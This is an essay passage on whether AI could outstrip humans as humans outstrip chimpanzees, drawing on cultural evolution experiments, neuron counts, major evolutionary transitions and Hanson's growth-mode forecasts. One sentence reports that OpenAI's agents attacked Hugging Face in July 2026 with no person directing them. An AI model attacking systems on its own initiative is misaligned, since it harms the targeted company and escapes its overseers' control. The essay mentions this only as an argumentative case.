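Some AI systems invent things, which markets and libraries don't do. This fits more easily into the idea of "machine culture", which *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines as culture that machines mediate or generate. The paper argues that AI is changing all three parts of cultural evolution: variation, transmission and selection. Recommendation algorithms affect which ideas people see and copy, chatbots pass ideas on, and machines also produce new ones.

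The standard example of a new idea from AI is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human making that move at one in 10,000. It had found the move by playing against itself, not by imitating people. Human players have since improved by studying how such programs play.

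*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on when people keep a machine's discovery. In it, 1,155 people played a game in which they chose ten moves through a network of links, each of which lost them up to 50 points or earned them up to 400. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400 points. People rarely tried this because they dislike losses.

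The researchers arranged the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, which trained on 1,000 networks in the time people needed for six. Players in later generations saw the scores of some earlier players and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine.

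In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, people learned it. In nine of them, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone, and in the other six it died out. Between 30% and 50% of the later players in these populations could describe the strategy in words, which means many of them understood it and were not just copying moves.

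Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will last among people if it is hard for them to find, easy for them to learn and visibly better than what they already do. *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an earlier experiment in which people copied a better solution from an AI, but later learners did not adopt it. The strategy that did succeed was simple enough to state in one sentence ("take the losses first"), but many discoveries are not that simple. For example, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues note that biologists have not learned to predict protein shapes themselves by studying AlphaFold.

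If people can learn what a machine has discovered, they soon close the gap in knowledge. They can still use a machine whose discoveries they can't learn, and the gap is then between people who have the machine and people who don't. Neither case puts AI above humanity in the way that humans are above chimpanzees, as long as people still decide what to use the discoveries for.

### When people do little of the work

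That condition may not last. Farrell and colleagues support their view partly by noting that large models depend heavily on people, who write the training text, rate the answers and supply the prompts. Some results suggest that this dependence is hard to escape. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained naively on its own output loses more of the rarer patterns in its data with each round of retraining.

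But they also cite models that improved by producing training data in more sophisticated ways, and games show how far a system can get when it can check its own results. AlphaGo Zero needed people to supply only the rules and the aim of winning. Its knowledge of Go was therefore not a summary of human culture, although people could add it to their culture afterwards.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is another difficult case. No person told OpenAI's agents to attack the company, and no library catalogue has done anything similar. Farrell and colleagues could answer that a harmful surprise doesn't prove that a system is an agent, because social technologies also do harm that nobody chose. They trace the financial crisis of 2008 partly to central banks that had reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing.

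However, a market consists of what people do, and there would be no prices if everyone stopped trading, whereas AI agents can work on a task unattended for hours. If they take over more of the research that produces the next AI systems, less and less of what those systems can do will come from people. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle learn about the world and set goals as people do, though when they wrote in early 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from this. Their argument is therefore about one kind of AI and can't rule out a large gap between humans and another kind.

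The idea of machine culture could still apply after this change, but that culture might no longer include many people. If AI systems learned mostly from each other and passed on techniques that no person could follow, they would have something like a culture of their own. We could then compare that culture with human culture, which is very close to the comparison that proponents of this view reject.

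The composite individual faces a similar problem, because it lasts only while each partner contributes something. In the early 2000s, a person working with a chess program could often beat a program playing alone. As the programs improved, the person had less to add. Companies might keep people longer than chess teams did, since somebody has to repair the machines and sign the contracts, and customers may insist on dealing with a person. These reasons could weaken as AI improves.

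Biology has a precedent for this too. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of chinchillas, has lost its mitochondria altogether and gets its energy in another way.

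## What set humans apart from other animals

Whether AI could surpass humans as far as humans surpass other animals depends partly on what set humans apart. If the cause was better brains, machines with better minds than ours might get ahead of us in the same way. If the cause was shared and accumulated knowledge, the comparison with chimpanzees gives less reason to expect another leap. Yudkowsky's argument from hominid brains relies on the better-brain explanation, while Vinding's argument that nobody can repeat the leap relies mostly on culture.

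### How big the gap is

The gap in control over the world is the easiest to quantify. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates how much carbon each major group of living things contains. Humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes, livestock 0.1 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion. Humans and livestock together therefore outweigh all wild mammals by more than twenty to one.

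A group's total weight is a poor measure of how much control it has. Bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, and even if that estimate is ten times too high, they still outweigh humans more than a hundredfold. Termites together weigh about as much as humans, and livestock weigh more, though humans control them.

About half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kg died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and Bar-On and colleagues say human activity contributed to this. By their figures, the total mass of wild land mammals has since fallen to about a seventh of what it was, while the mass of all mammals has quadrupled because there are so many people, cattle and pigs. However, *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes people who repeat these figures for ignoring how uncertain the estimate of prehistoric wild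 mammals is. If there were more wild mammals than Bar-On and colleagues assumed, total mammal mass has grown less, but people have displaced even more wild animals.

The pattern is similar for transport. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* measures movement by multiplying mass by distance traveled, and finds that passenger cars account for about as much movement each year as all life on Earth.

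Accumulated knowledge has no unit of measurement, but humans are clearly far ahead of other animals here too. In *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, Gabora and Smith (2018) think it would be hard to argue that any other species comes close to the human capacity to keep adding to its culture.

The gap in individual cognition is much harder to measure. Adult humans have spent decades learning words, numbers and how tests work, so their test results reflect culture as well as the brain. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing apes with very young children.

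### Apes, toddlers and a chimpanzee called Ayumu

In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The children and the chimpanzees got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans 59%. Other tests were social, such as copying a solution or using someone's gaze to find a reward. The children got about 74% of these right, and both kinds of ape only about a third.

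Herrmann's team concluded that humans start life with a particular talent for learning from other people, rather than with more general intelligence than apes. This talent then lets them learn everything else. Their findings are some of the best evidence for the cultural explanation.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The experimenters were human, so the apes had to learn from another species while the children learned from their own. The children's brains also still had much growing to do, so we can't tell from equal scores at two and a half whether the later gap in physical reasoning comes from schooling or from a brain that keeps maturing in ways a chimpanzee's doesn't.

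Another experiment from 2007 seemed to show a chimpanzee beating people. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed numerals on a touchscreen, covered them with white squares, and rewarded the player for touching the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of the trials right, while university students got about 40%.

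But Ayumu had practised a great deal, and the students hadn't. In 2009 and 2010, two other teams trained people on the task, and those people did as well as Ayumu or better. The teams trained very few people, but one is enough to show that a human brain can do it. Ayumu was also the best of the chimpanzees in the study. So Vinding's claim that chimpanzees have better working memory is too strong, though the two species are still strikingly close.

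Similar scores on simple tasks are weak evidence that minds are similar in general. If two people can both lift ten kilograms, one may still be able to lift much more than the other.

### Learning what you could not invent

Cumulative culture needs individuals who can learn a technique and then add to it. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested for this ability with a puzzle box that had three stages, each harder than the last and offering a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the final stage and four more had reached the middle one. No capuchin monkey reached the final stage in 53 hours. Three- and four-year-old children had only two and a half hours, but in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the final stage.

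The children explained things to each other, copied each other and gave away some of their rewards, all of which the chimpanzees and capuchins rarely or never did. Children who received more of this help got further. But four-year-olds have grown up among buttons, dials and doors, so the box was probably less strange to them than to the animals.

Two studies from 2024 suggest that other animals can learn from each other something too difficult to invent alone, which many researchers used to think only humans could do. Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing one tab out of the way, for no reward, and then pushing another. Bees that had the box for up to 24 days never learned to open it. The researchers trained a few bees by temporarily putting a reward at the first step, and then paired them with untrained bees. Five of the 15 untrained bees learned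 to open the box, although they never got a reward for the first step.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues did something similar with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned.

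In both studies, though, people invented the behavior, and neither the bees nor the chimpanzees added a step of their own. The studies show that one component of cumulative culture exists even in an insect with roughly a million neurons, so the human advantage may be that humans do the same thing far more reliably.

A difference in how reliably a group passes on knowledge can have large effects. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fixed share p of everything it knows. The group's total levels off at 10/(1 − p). If p is 50%, the group never has more than 20 techniques. If p is 90% it can reach 100, and if p is 99% it can reach 1,000. Members of the last group are only about twice as good at passing things on as members of the first, but they end up with fifty times as much knowledge. A moderate difference between individual brains could therefore cause a huge difference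 in culture.

### A larger primate brain

The simplest version of the better-brain explanation is that humans have more neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count them. Researchers turn brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, mark the nuclei that come from neurons, and count samples under a microscope.

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that an average human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Rodent neurons get larger as rodent brains do, so a rodent with ten times as many neurons needs a brain 35 times the size, while a primate needs one only about 11 times the size. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human one would contain about 12 billion neurons, and a typical primate brain of that weight would contain about 93 billion. By this measure, humans have an ordinary but very big primate brain. Herculano-Houzel's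 chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) uses the same scaling rules to predict that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion.

Elephants seem to have more neurons than humans, so perhaps what matters is the number in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, where much of thinking takes place. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in one African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is heavily involved in movement. Its cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in humans.

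Whales are hard to fit with the idea that humans are cleverer because they have more neurons in the cortex. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is almost twice the human figure, and they concluded that the number of neurons can't explain why humans are cleverer. They examined ten animals, but counted only about 200 neurons in each, in thin slices, and scaled up.

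Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think that method gives far too high a number for whales. An earlier study used it to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in minke whales, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 3.2 billion with the suspension method. They expect pilot whales to have about 3 billion too. This is a strong challenge, but it is based on half of one brain from a different species, and Herculano-Houzel is a co-author. Settling the matter would require using both methods on the same pilot whale. The human figure is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the cortex range from 10 to 21 billion neurons.

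Even if Herculano-Houzel is right about whales, a threefold increase in neurons does not by itself explain why humans have science. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, but by her own estimates gorillas have about three times as many as baboons, and gorillas have nothing like science. She suggests that extra neurons add more in a brain that is already large, and that there might be a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a similar threshold. No living primate has a brain between a gorilla's and a human's in size, so nobody can check whether either threshold existed or where it was.

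The arrangement of the neurons may also matter. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* says that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. That comparison goes back to the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, and Herculano-Houzel says modern measurements have overturned the idea that this region is unusually large in humans.

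Culture may even have helped the human brain grow larger. Herculano-Houzel estimated in 2013 that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that humans gained since an ape-like ancestor need an extra 360. Great apes already spend much of the day feeding and probably couldn't find that much more food. Cooked food is quicker to eat and provides more energy. If cooking supplied the energy for the larger brain, as she suggests, then the brain that seems to explain human techniques is itself partly the result of a technique people learned from each other.

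### A difference in kind?

Some psychologists doubt that the human mind differs from an ape's only in degree. Povinelli (2004), in *Of apes & men*, argues that chimpanzees form concepts only of things they can observe, such as faces, trees and threatening postures. Humans also form concepts of things nobody can observe, including forces, beliefs and gods.

Povinelli's team tested this by letting chimpanzees beg for food from two people, one with a blindfold over her eyes and the other with one over her mouth. Two-year-old children asked the person who could see them, but the chimpanzees didn't. Povinelli accepts that chimpanzees regularly deceive each other, but thinks they do it by predicting behaviour from other behaviour, without any idea of what another animal believes.

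In 2008, Povinelli, Derek Penn and Keith Holyoak extended this into a general theory. They argued that many animals notice when two things look or behave alike, but only humans reinterpret what they notice in terms of abstract roles. A person can see that a password is to an account what a key is to a door, though the pairs look nothing alike. They thought that this ability underlies analogy, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, and that Darwin was wrong to call the difference between humans and animals one of degree.

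Later evidence has made the strongest version of this view harder to defend. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues gave some apes a screen that looked opaque from a distance but was see-through up close, and gave others a similar-looking screen that was opaque. All the apes then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a screen while someone else moved an object. The apes who had experienced the opaque screen tended to look at the place where the person had last seen the object, as if expecting the person to search there. Nothing in the film showed what the person could see, so the apes seem to have worked it out from their own experience. Povinelli could reply that a glance falls far short of an explanation in terms of beliefs.

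Abstract reasoning may also depend partly on culture. Chimpanzees that have learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different" are better at matching pairs of objects by whether the two objects in each pair are the same or different. If two symbols can improve a chimpanzee's reasoning, a whole language might explain some of the reasoning ability that Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli attribute to the human brain.

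### Brains without culture, and culture without the brain

The cleanest way to separate the effects of human brains and human culture would be to give an ape human culture and withhold it from a person. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried the first in 1931, when they began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua was ahead of the boy in several ways at first, but she never learned to speak, so growing up in a human home evidently isn't enough without a human brain.

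Nobody could ethically do the second experiment, but explorers have sometimes come close by accident. Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people lived on, but probably didn't prepare it safely. They grew weaker the more they ate, and died in a place where other people were raising families. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses cases like this to argue that human success depends much less on individual problem-solving than most people think.

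Henrich's most ambitious example is Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with a much simpler set of tools than mainland peoples had. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in the island's older sites, but not in later ones. In 2004, Henrich proposed that the population was too small to maintain its most difficult skills.

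His model assumes that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread of β, and a few learners do better than their teacher. The change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. Take a difficult skill with α = 9 and β = 1. With 10,000 learners, skill rises by about 0.8 each generation. With 4,000, it falls by about 0.1, and people slowly lose the skill although nobody has become less intelligent.

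Critics such as Dwight Read and Krist Vaesen dispute both the model and the history. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and wallabies provided more food for the effort, which would make it a sensible choice and not a loss of important knowledge. Among hunter-gatherers, the environment seems to predict the complexity of tools better than population size does, although a study of ten Pacific island societies found more kinds of fishing equipment where there were more people. Tasmania is a doubtful example of a population forgetting what it knew, but the cultural explanation doesn't need it. The deaths of Burke and Wills show how little a good brain can do in an unfamiliar place without local knowledge.

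These cases make it hard to say how much of the gap comes from brains and how much from culture, much as it is hard to say how much of a field's area comes from its length. Human culture was not enough for Gua without a human brain, and the explorers' brains were not enough without the relevant culture.

### The long wait for farming

*Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) compiled braincase volumes for 193 fossils from the human line. The average was 454 millilitres for the species before *Homo*, 1,012 for early and middle *Homo*, and 1,443 for Neanderthals and modern humans.

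| Years ago (approximate) | What changed |
|---|---|
| 5 to 6 million | The human and chimpanzee lines split |
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools |
| 2.1 million | Brains begin to grow much faster |
| 1.7 to 1.8 million | Symmetrical hand axes |
| 300,000 | Wooden spears and regular use of fire |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | People with modern anatomy |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | Ornaments, elaborate burials and many specialised tools |
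| 12,000 | Farming |
| 5,000 | Writing |

Stone tools appeared more than a million years before brains began to grow rapidly, so the first toolmakers had brains not much larger than an ape's. Toolmaking may therefore have helped select for bigger brains. Hand axes, which were harder to make, appeared only after brains had begun to grow. This fits the idea that brains and culture each made the other more useful.

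People with full-sized brains then lived by hunting and gathering for well over 100,000 years, most of our species' history, before farming began. This shows that such a brain isn't enough for advanced technology. Anyone who credits the whole gap to better brains has to explain the delay.

Brains could still be important despite the delay, since no species with a smaller brain has invented farming of the human kind. Brains may also have changed during that time, because a fossil skull shows a brain's size and rough shape but very little about how it worked. Gabora and Smith suggest that people became able to switch between focused and free-associating thought some time after their brains reached modern size, and that this made culture much more creative. They call their account speculative and acknowledge that archaeologists disagree about whether there was a sudden change, because many of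 the things that appeared in Europe 40,000 to 50,000 years ago had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier.

A late change in the brain is a poor explanation for farming. People began farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, and their ancestors had separated long before. A gene that arose shortly before farming began could hardly have reached them all. People must have been able to farm long before they did, and something else, perhaps the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age, made it worthwhile.

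Accumulation alone can also produce a long delay. Suppose people know ten techniques, and the number doubles every 20,000 years. After 100,000 years they know 320, and after 200,000 they know more than 10,000, half of which they acquired in the last 20,000 years. From a distance, this looks like a long period of little change followed by a sudden advance, although neither the brains nor the rate of growth changed. Weber similarly suggests that an archaeologist 40,000 years from now would probably see the last century of steady progress in computing and genetics as one sudden leap.

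The gap in control between humans and chimpanzees opened in stages, and hunter-gatherers with spears and fire were already well ahead. Members of *Homo* had spread from Africa into Asia by about 1.8 million years ago, while chimpanzees never left the African forests and woodlands. The great wave of extinctions among large mammals began tens of thousands of years before farming. The record doesn't support the writer David Chapman's claim, quoted by a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years.

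### Why chimpanzees don't rule leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that greater intelligence doesn't normally lead to control, because we don't see this elsewhere in nature. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't manage leopards or confine them to reserves, and leopards sometimes kill them. The author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the others.

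The comparison between humans and gorillas is weak evidence for a general rule that smarter species dominate others. Humans are the only clear case of a species using its intelligence to dominate all the others, and many smarter species just live alongside less intelligent ones. Intelligence takes a lot of energy, and it brings power only to an animal that can act on it. An elephant may understand a good deal about its surroundings, but it can't make a spear or pass on what it knows in writing.

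Even in a direct contest, the more intelligent side doesn't always win. One commenter gives the example of two drivers heading straight at each other, where whoever swerves loses. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel will beat a more intelligent one who can still swerve.

But the comparison with leopards is little reassurance about AI. Chimpanzees and leopards mostly want different things, whereas companies are building AI to do the same work as people. More importantly, chimpanzees lack the language, cooperation and accumulated knowledge that let humans turn intelligence into power. AI systems already use human language, and they can work through human tools and institutions. An AI that was cleverer than people would therefore be much better placed to turn that advantage into power than a chimpanzee that is cleverer than a leopard.

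### What each explanation implies for machines

If the number of neurons set humans apart, larger artificial networks might bring another large gain in individual cognition. The primate evidence gives this only limited support. A threefold increase in neurons accompanied a transformation between apes and humans, but no change as dramatic between baboons and gorillas. Artificial networks also learn differently and from different material, so nobody can predict their abilities by converting parameters into an equivalent number of neurons.

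If Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right that the ability to reason about abstract roles makes humans different in kind from other animals, we need to know whether machines have it too. A machine could excel at many tasks without this ability. Even if it had the ability, it would only have caught up with humans in this respect, and it would need some further ability to differ from humans in kind.

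If culture set humans apart from other animals, AI has a head start, because language models learn from so much of what people have written. One commenter on the forum post says the same computing power and code would have achieved very little in 1950, because there was no internet to learn from. On this view, today's systems owe much of their ability to human culture, and their first rapid gains came partly from catching up with it.

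Another commenter largely agrees with Vinding that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and adds that only speed is left to improve. The model of ten techniques per generation supports part of this view. A group that keeps half its knowledge never gets beyond 20 techniques. After 100 generations, a group that keeps 99% has about 630, and a group with perfect copying has 1,000. Software can copy itself perfectly, but people with writing and schools already keep so much of what matters that perfect copying would add comparatively little.

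AI systems might invent more in each generation as well as go through generations faster. If they invented a thousand techniques per generation instead of ten, and a generation took a week, they could build up a vast lead in knowledge without crossing any new threshold. The cultural explanation is therefore compatible with a very large gap, but the size of the gap would depend on how fast AI systems could discover things that people hadn't already found.

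Running more copies of an AI system may speed up progress by much less than the increase in copies. In Henrich's formula, progress depends on the logarithm of the number of learners. With perfect copying (α = 0) and β = 1, a thousand learners gain about 7.5 units of skill per generation and a million gain about 14.4, so a thousand times as many learners make progress less than twice as fast. Copies of the same AI system might do worse, because they would tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes. But a million copies could also split up to work on different problems, which the formula leaves out.

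People also know a good deal that isn't written down. The Yandruwandha learned to prepare nardoo from their relatives, and Burke and Wills had no book that explained it. Surgeons, farmers and laboratory technicians still learn much of their work by watching and practising. An AI system that has only read about such work would have to learn the rest from people or by trial and error.

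## Whether past transitions predict the next one

Even if we could fully explain the human gap, we still wouldn't know how big the next one will be. Under Premise 4, new processes open gaps of similar size, but we can't learn the usual size from one case. Some writers look for more cases in the history of life before humans, and others in economic history.

### Eight transitions in the history of life

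The usual place to start is the list that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry published in 1995.

| Before | After | What changed | Does the older form survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments | Molecules that helped each other stayed together | No known examples |
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | Cells copied linked genes together | No known cells |
| RNA as both genes and enzymes | DNA genes and protein enzymes | Different molecules took over storage and chemical work | No known cells, but some viruses still have RNA genes |
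| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | Eukaryotes | Some cells came to live inside others | Yes, in vast numbers |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Offspring combined genes from two parents | Yes |
| Single-celled protists | Animals, plants and fungi | Cells stayed together and specialised | Yes |
| Solitary animals | Colonies with non-breeding castes | Some members raised others' young | Yes |
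| Primate societies | Human societies with language | People passed on ideas in words | Yes, but every other species on the human branch has died out |

The older forms seem to have vanished in the first three cases and survived in the other five. Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, notes that the vast majority of prokaryotic lineages have never gone through a transition. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, warns against reading "transition" as replacement, since simpler and more complex forms of life usually end up coexisting.

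Competition for the same role may explain the early losses. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney, 2018) describes a theory in which a virus with DNA genes infected a cell with RNA genes. Over many generations, the viral DNA took over the work of the RNA genome, which eventually disappeared. The details are uncertain after so long, but if the theory is right, DNA replaced RNA because it did the same job in the same cell, whereas animals never took over the bacteria's way of life.

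None of this measures how far the newer forms surpassed the older ones. The list also doesn't show that life tends to become more complex. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) wrote in *The major evolutionary transitions* that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they do so in general. The first organisms were about as simple as living things can be, so even random change would have produced some more complex ones.

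### Do the eight belong together?

We can use past transitions to predict the next one only if they form a series, and biologists disagree about which events belong in it. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the 1995 list with two others. Nick Lane's ten great inventions include sight, warm blood and death, while Koonin's major transitions run from the first protein folds to the main groups of animals. To extend Lane's list, we would look for another invention as useful as the eye, while to extend Koonin's we might look for another burst of new kinds of organism.

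Critics also say that the 1995 list mixes new ways of passing on information with transitions in individuality. Okasha would keep only the transitions in individuality, because they are similar enough for a single theory to cover. He would drop the genetic code, the change from RNA to DNA, sex and language. Mills and colleagues likewise note that language doesn't fit the narrower definition. This is a serious problem for the argument about AI, because that argument depends on language and culture more than on any other entry.

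Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, drops sex from the list of major transitions but keeps language, and says the double definition is "a feature rather than a bug". He thinks the two kinds of change usually go together. For example, liver and nerve cells in the same body have the same genes, but when a liver cell divides, its daughters must remain liver cells. Animals therefore needed a system of inheritance on top of DNA before their cells could specialise.

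Szathmáry also describes a pattern that could connect language to the earlier cases. New systems of inheritance start out limited, with only a few possible messages, and some later become unlimited, with far more possible messages than there have ever been individuals to carry them. A monkey with five alarm calls can send five messages, while a language with 1,000 words has 10<sup>30</sup> possible strings of ten words, although most are nonsense. If this step made language so important, that supports Vinding's claim that the step can happen only once, because human language is already unlimited.

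Even if the eight belong together, they aren't a path to intelligence. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to use them as a list of the steps needed to produce humans. Ants evolved non-breeding castes, for example, but human ancestors never did. The steps other writers most often propose for such a path are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. By Mills and colleagues' figures, these came about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest interval was only two or three times the shortest. AI appeared roughly 300,000 years after the first *Homo sapiens*, an interval almost 3,000 times shorter than that average. Either the pace increased enormously once humans arrived, or AI is part of human history and not the next step on this path.

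Some transitions happened more than once, which allows a better biological test of premise 4. Over a billion years ago, a eukaryotic cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, and that cell's descendants include more than 500,000 species of land plants. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago, but biologists know of only three photosynthetic species descended from it. Multicellular life has evolved at least sixteen times, according to an estimate Okasha cites, but most of those lineages never became nearly as varied as animals or plants. Szathmáry calls such cases "limited transitions".

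So similar transitions can have very different results, perhaps partly because the first lineage to make a change takes most of the opportunities. By the time *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis, plants and algae were already living almost everywhere with enough light. Many of the small cases are missing from the fossil record, because a lineage with three species can easily die out without leaving a recognisable trace. Anyone who looks only at the transitions biologists remember will overestimate the effect of a typical one.

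### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history is easier to quantify than the history of life. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) treats it as a few long periods of steady growth, or growth modes. World output doubles at regular intervals during a mode, and the intervals become much shorter when a new mode takes over.

Nobody recorded world output in the Stone Age, so Hanson mostly uses a series of estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. Most people lived close to subsistence until recently, and when income per person hardly changes, output grows about as fast as the population. De Long could therefore estimate output from population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates, and the resulting series has 54 data points covering the last two million years.

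He then combined the old and new modes with a formula that economists use for goods that can partly replace each other. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, the total is

C = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>.

When a is 1, the two modes add up. When a is large, total growth switches abruptly to the faster mode, and when a is close to zero the change is very gradual. Hanson's best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For the arrival of industry, a was 0.094, perhaps because farming and industry helped each other, as when factories made better ploughs, which freed farm workers for factory jobs.

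| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size, for comparison | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by the earlier speed-up factors of 246, 152 and 144 gives new doubling times of about 9, 15 and 16 days. In an economy that doubled every 16 days, output would grow more than seven-million-fold in a year. In his December 2000 abstract, Hanson says that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

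The date is much less certain than the speed. Output grew a few hundredfold during each of the earlier modes. If industry had ended after the same amount of growth as hunting or farming, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

Hanson doesn't claim to know how an economy could grow so fast. He suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a minimum size or density before it can start. It could then exist on a small scale for a long time before it noticeably affected total output. The number of scientific journals, for example, was doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took about a century to double. In 2000 he pointed to computer hardware, which had been doubling every year or two for decades, as a possible sign of the next mode.

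### Leaving out a transition

The three speed-ups all fall between 144 and 246, which looks remarkably regular, but the first compares brain sizes with human populations, so only the other two compare the same kind of quantity. Changing the number of transitions shows how fragile the result is.

If we leave out farming and treat the change from hunting to industry as a single transition, the speed-up is 224,000 divided by 6.3, or about 36,000. If the next transition sped up growth by the same factor, output would double every 93 minutes. Leaving out farming is an unreasonable way to describe history, but the method of calculation is the same as before.

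Adding a transition also changes the forecast. In another version of the model, Hanson simply added up four modes, and the best fit had an extra one between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. This version gives a current doubling time of 15 years and a next one of about 20 days to four years. The forecast can therefore range from 93 minutes to four years, a factor of more than 20,000, depending on how we count the steps.

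Hanson's forecasts also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an email from that June, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. Two years later he preferred a model that gave one to three weeks, though nothing new had happened in the economy since the email.

We can also ask what someone could have predicted before industry began. Farming made growth 246 times faster, so another speedup of the same size would have cut the doubling time from 909 years to about 3.7. Hanson's estimate for industry is 6.3 years, so the prediction is fairly good for such a large change. But the world economy has never grown that fast. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years, which he attributed to the move to industry being only half complete.

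Enough time has passed to check that explanation. In his model, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, so the growth rate that year should be the average of the two, about 5.7%. World output actually grew by 3% to 4% a year in the 2010s, with no sign of the steady acceleration the model requires. Hanson did a similar check using only data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22 times by 2000, and the version with four modes predicted 35 times. Output actually grew 37 times. So the model with the most dramatic forecast of the next mode did worse both at predicting twentieth-century growth and at fitting the years since.

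### One curve or several steps

The economist Michael Kremer had explained the same history in 1993 without any separate modes. His idea was that more people have more ideas, and that better techniques allow the land to feed more people. Suppose technology improves at a rate proportional to the population N, and the population quickly grows to whatever technology will support. Then

dN/dt = kN<sup>2</sup>,

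where k is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years.

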